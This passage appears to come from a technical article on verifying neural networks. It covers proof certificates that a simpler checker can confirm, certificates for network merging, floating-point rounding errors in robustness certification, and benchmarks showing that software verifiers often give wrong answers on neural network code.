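One way to avoid trusting a verifier is to make it produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the certificate can be a tree of cases with a contradiction at the end of each branch.

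For network A, the earlier proof with a single split is already such a tree, with upper bounds of 0 and 0.5 in its two cases. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each bound follows from the network, and that each case contradicts an output of 0.6 or more. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the proof. If a rounding error has made the certificate invalid, the checker rejects it, so the user is left with no proof instead of a false one.

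Elboher and colleagues point out that certificates can take up a lot of memory, and that a verifier may have to switch off optimisations its certificates don't support. In 2025 the competition's organisers described mandatory certificates for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal, and Ladner and colleagues later did the same.

For a merged network, a certificate for the back end's answer isn't enough, because it doesn't cover the original network. On network C, where merging lowered the output, the back end's proof about the merged network was correct, but its conclusion didn't hold for the original. The proof-producing loop of Elboher and colleagues therefore also generates a certificate for the merging step, which shows that an UNSAT answer carries over to the original network. No valid certificate of this kind could exist for network C with the limit of 2.5, so a correct checker would have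 caught the error.

The two certificates are independent, so any merging method with a suitable proof rule can supply the one for merging, and any verifier that produces certificates can supply the other. In the early rounds, the loop can save work by using a faster verifier that doesn't produce certificates, but it then has to solve the last query twice. The design has not been evaluated yet, so it's unclear whether the smaller merged network saves more work than the extra proof adds.

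Even a perfect certificate of this kind covers only the real-valued network. The checker must also interpret the network file correctly. If it made the same mistake about average pooling as auto_LiRPA, it could accept a false proof.

### Proofs that include the deployed arithmetic

Murray solves this by bounding the rounding errors separately and adding them to the margin the certifier requires. Suppose L·ε is 0.6 and the margin is 0.7, so the real-valued check succeeds. If rounding could reduce the margin by up to 0.2 somewhere in the ball, the certifier would require a margin above 0.8 and the check would fail.

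Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount even when their inputs are almost identical, so a bound of L times the distance between the inputs can fail however large L is. Murray's method keeps the original L and calculates how far the deployed outputs can be from the exact ones, for every input in the ball.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted, and takes milliseconds per image. It certified only slightly fewer images than the real-valued version, except on CIFAR-10, where the gap was larger. Measuring a network's errors against a high-precision run before deployment closed most of that gap.

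The comparison was with GPUPoly, a method from the verification toolbox ERAN. In single precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks because its allowance for rounding was too large. Murray calls ERAN sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues tested four other methods from the toolbox, all of which failed on the precision network and the hardest order network. A user therefore needs to know which precisions and orders a soundness claim covers.

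Murray's guarantee holds only if the deployed program rounds every operation to the nearest representable number and the activation functions introduce no rounding, which allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid. The mathematics has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier is a separate Python program without one.

Another approach is to make the deployed network perform its calculations in exactly the same way every time. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. *TAO* reports that existing systems for reproducible calculation are significantly slower and take significant engineering effort. The proof would also apply only to one computing environment, so a change of hardware or library could invalidate it.

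The most direct method is to verify the program code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program, in some cases because they tried every possible 32-bit input. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of the programs and incorrectly for 3%, so roughly one in five definite answers was wrong.

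The software verifiers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some programs call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose exact results depend on the library, but giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions barely helped. The verifiers have improved since researchers released an earlier version of the benchmark in 2023. Still, software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic can handle only much smaller networks than verifiers that assume real numbers can, and their answers aren't yet reliable enough to serve as an independent check.
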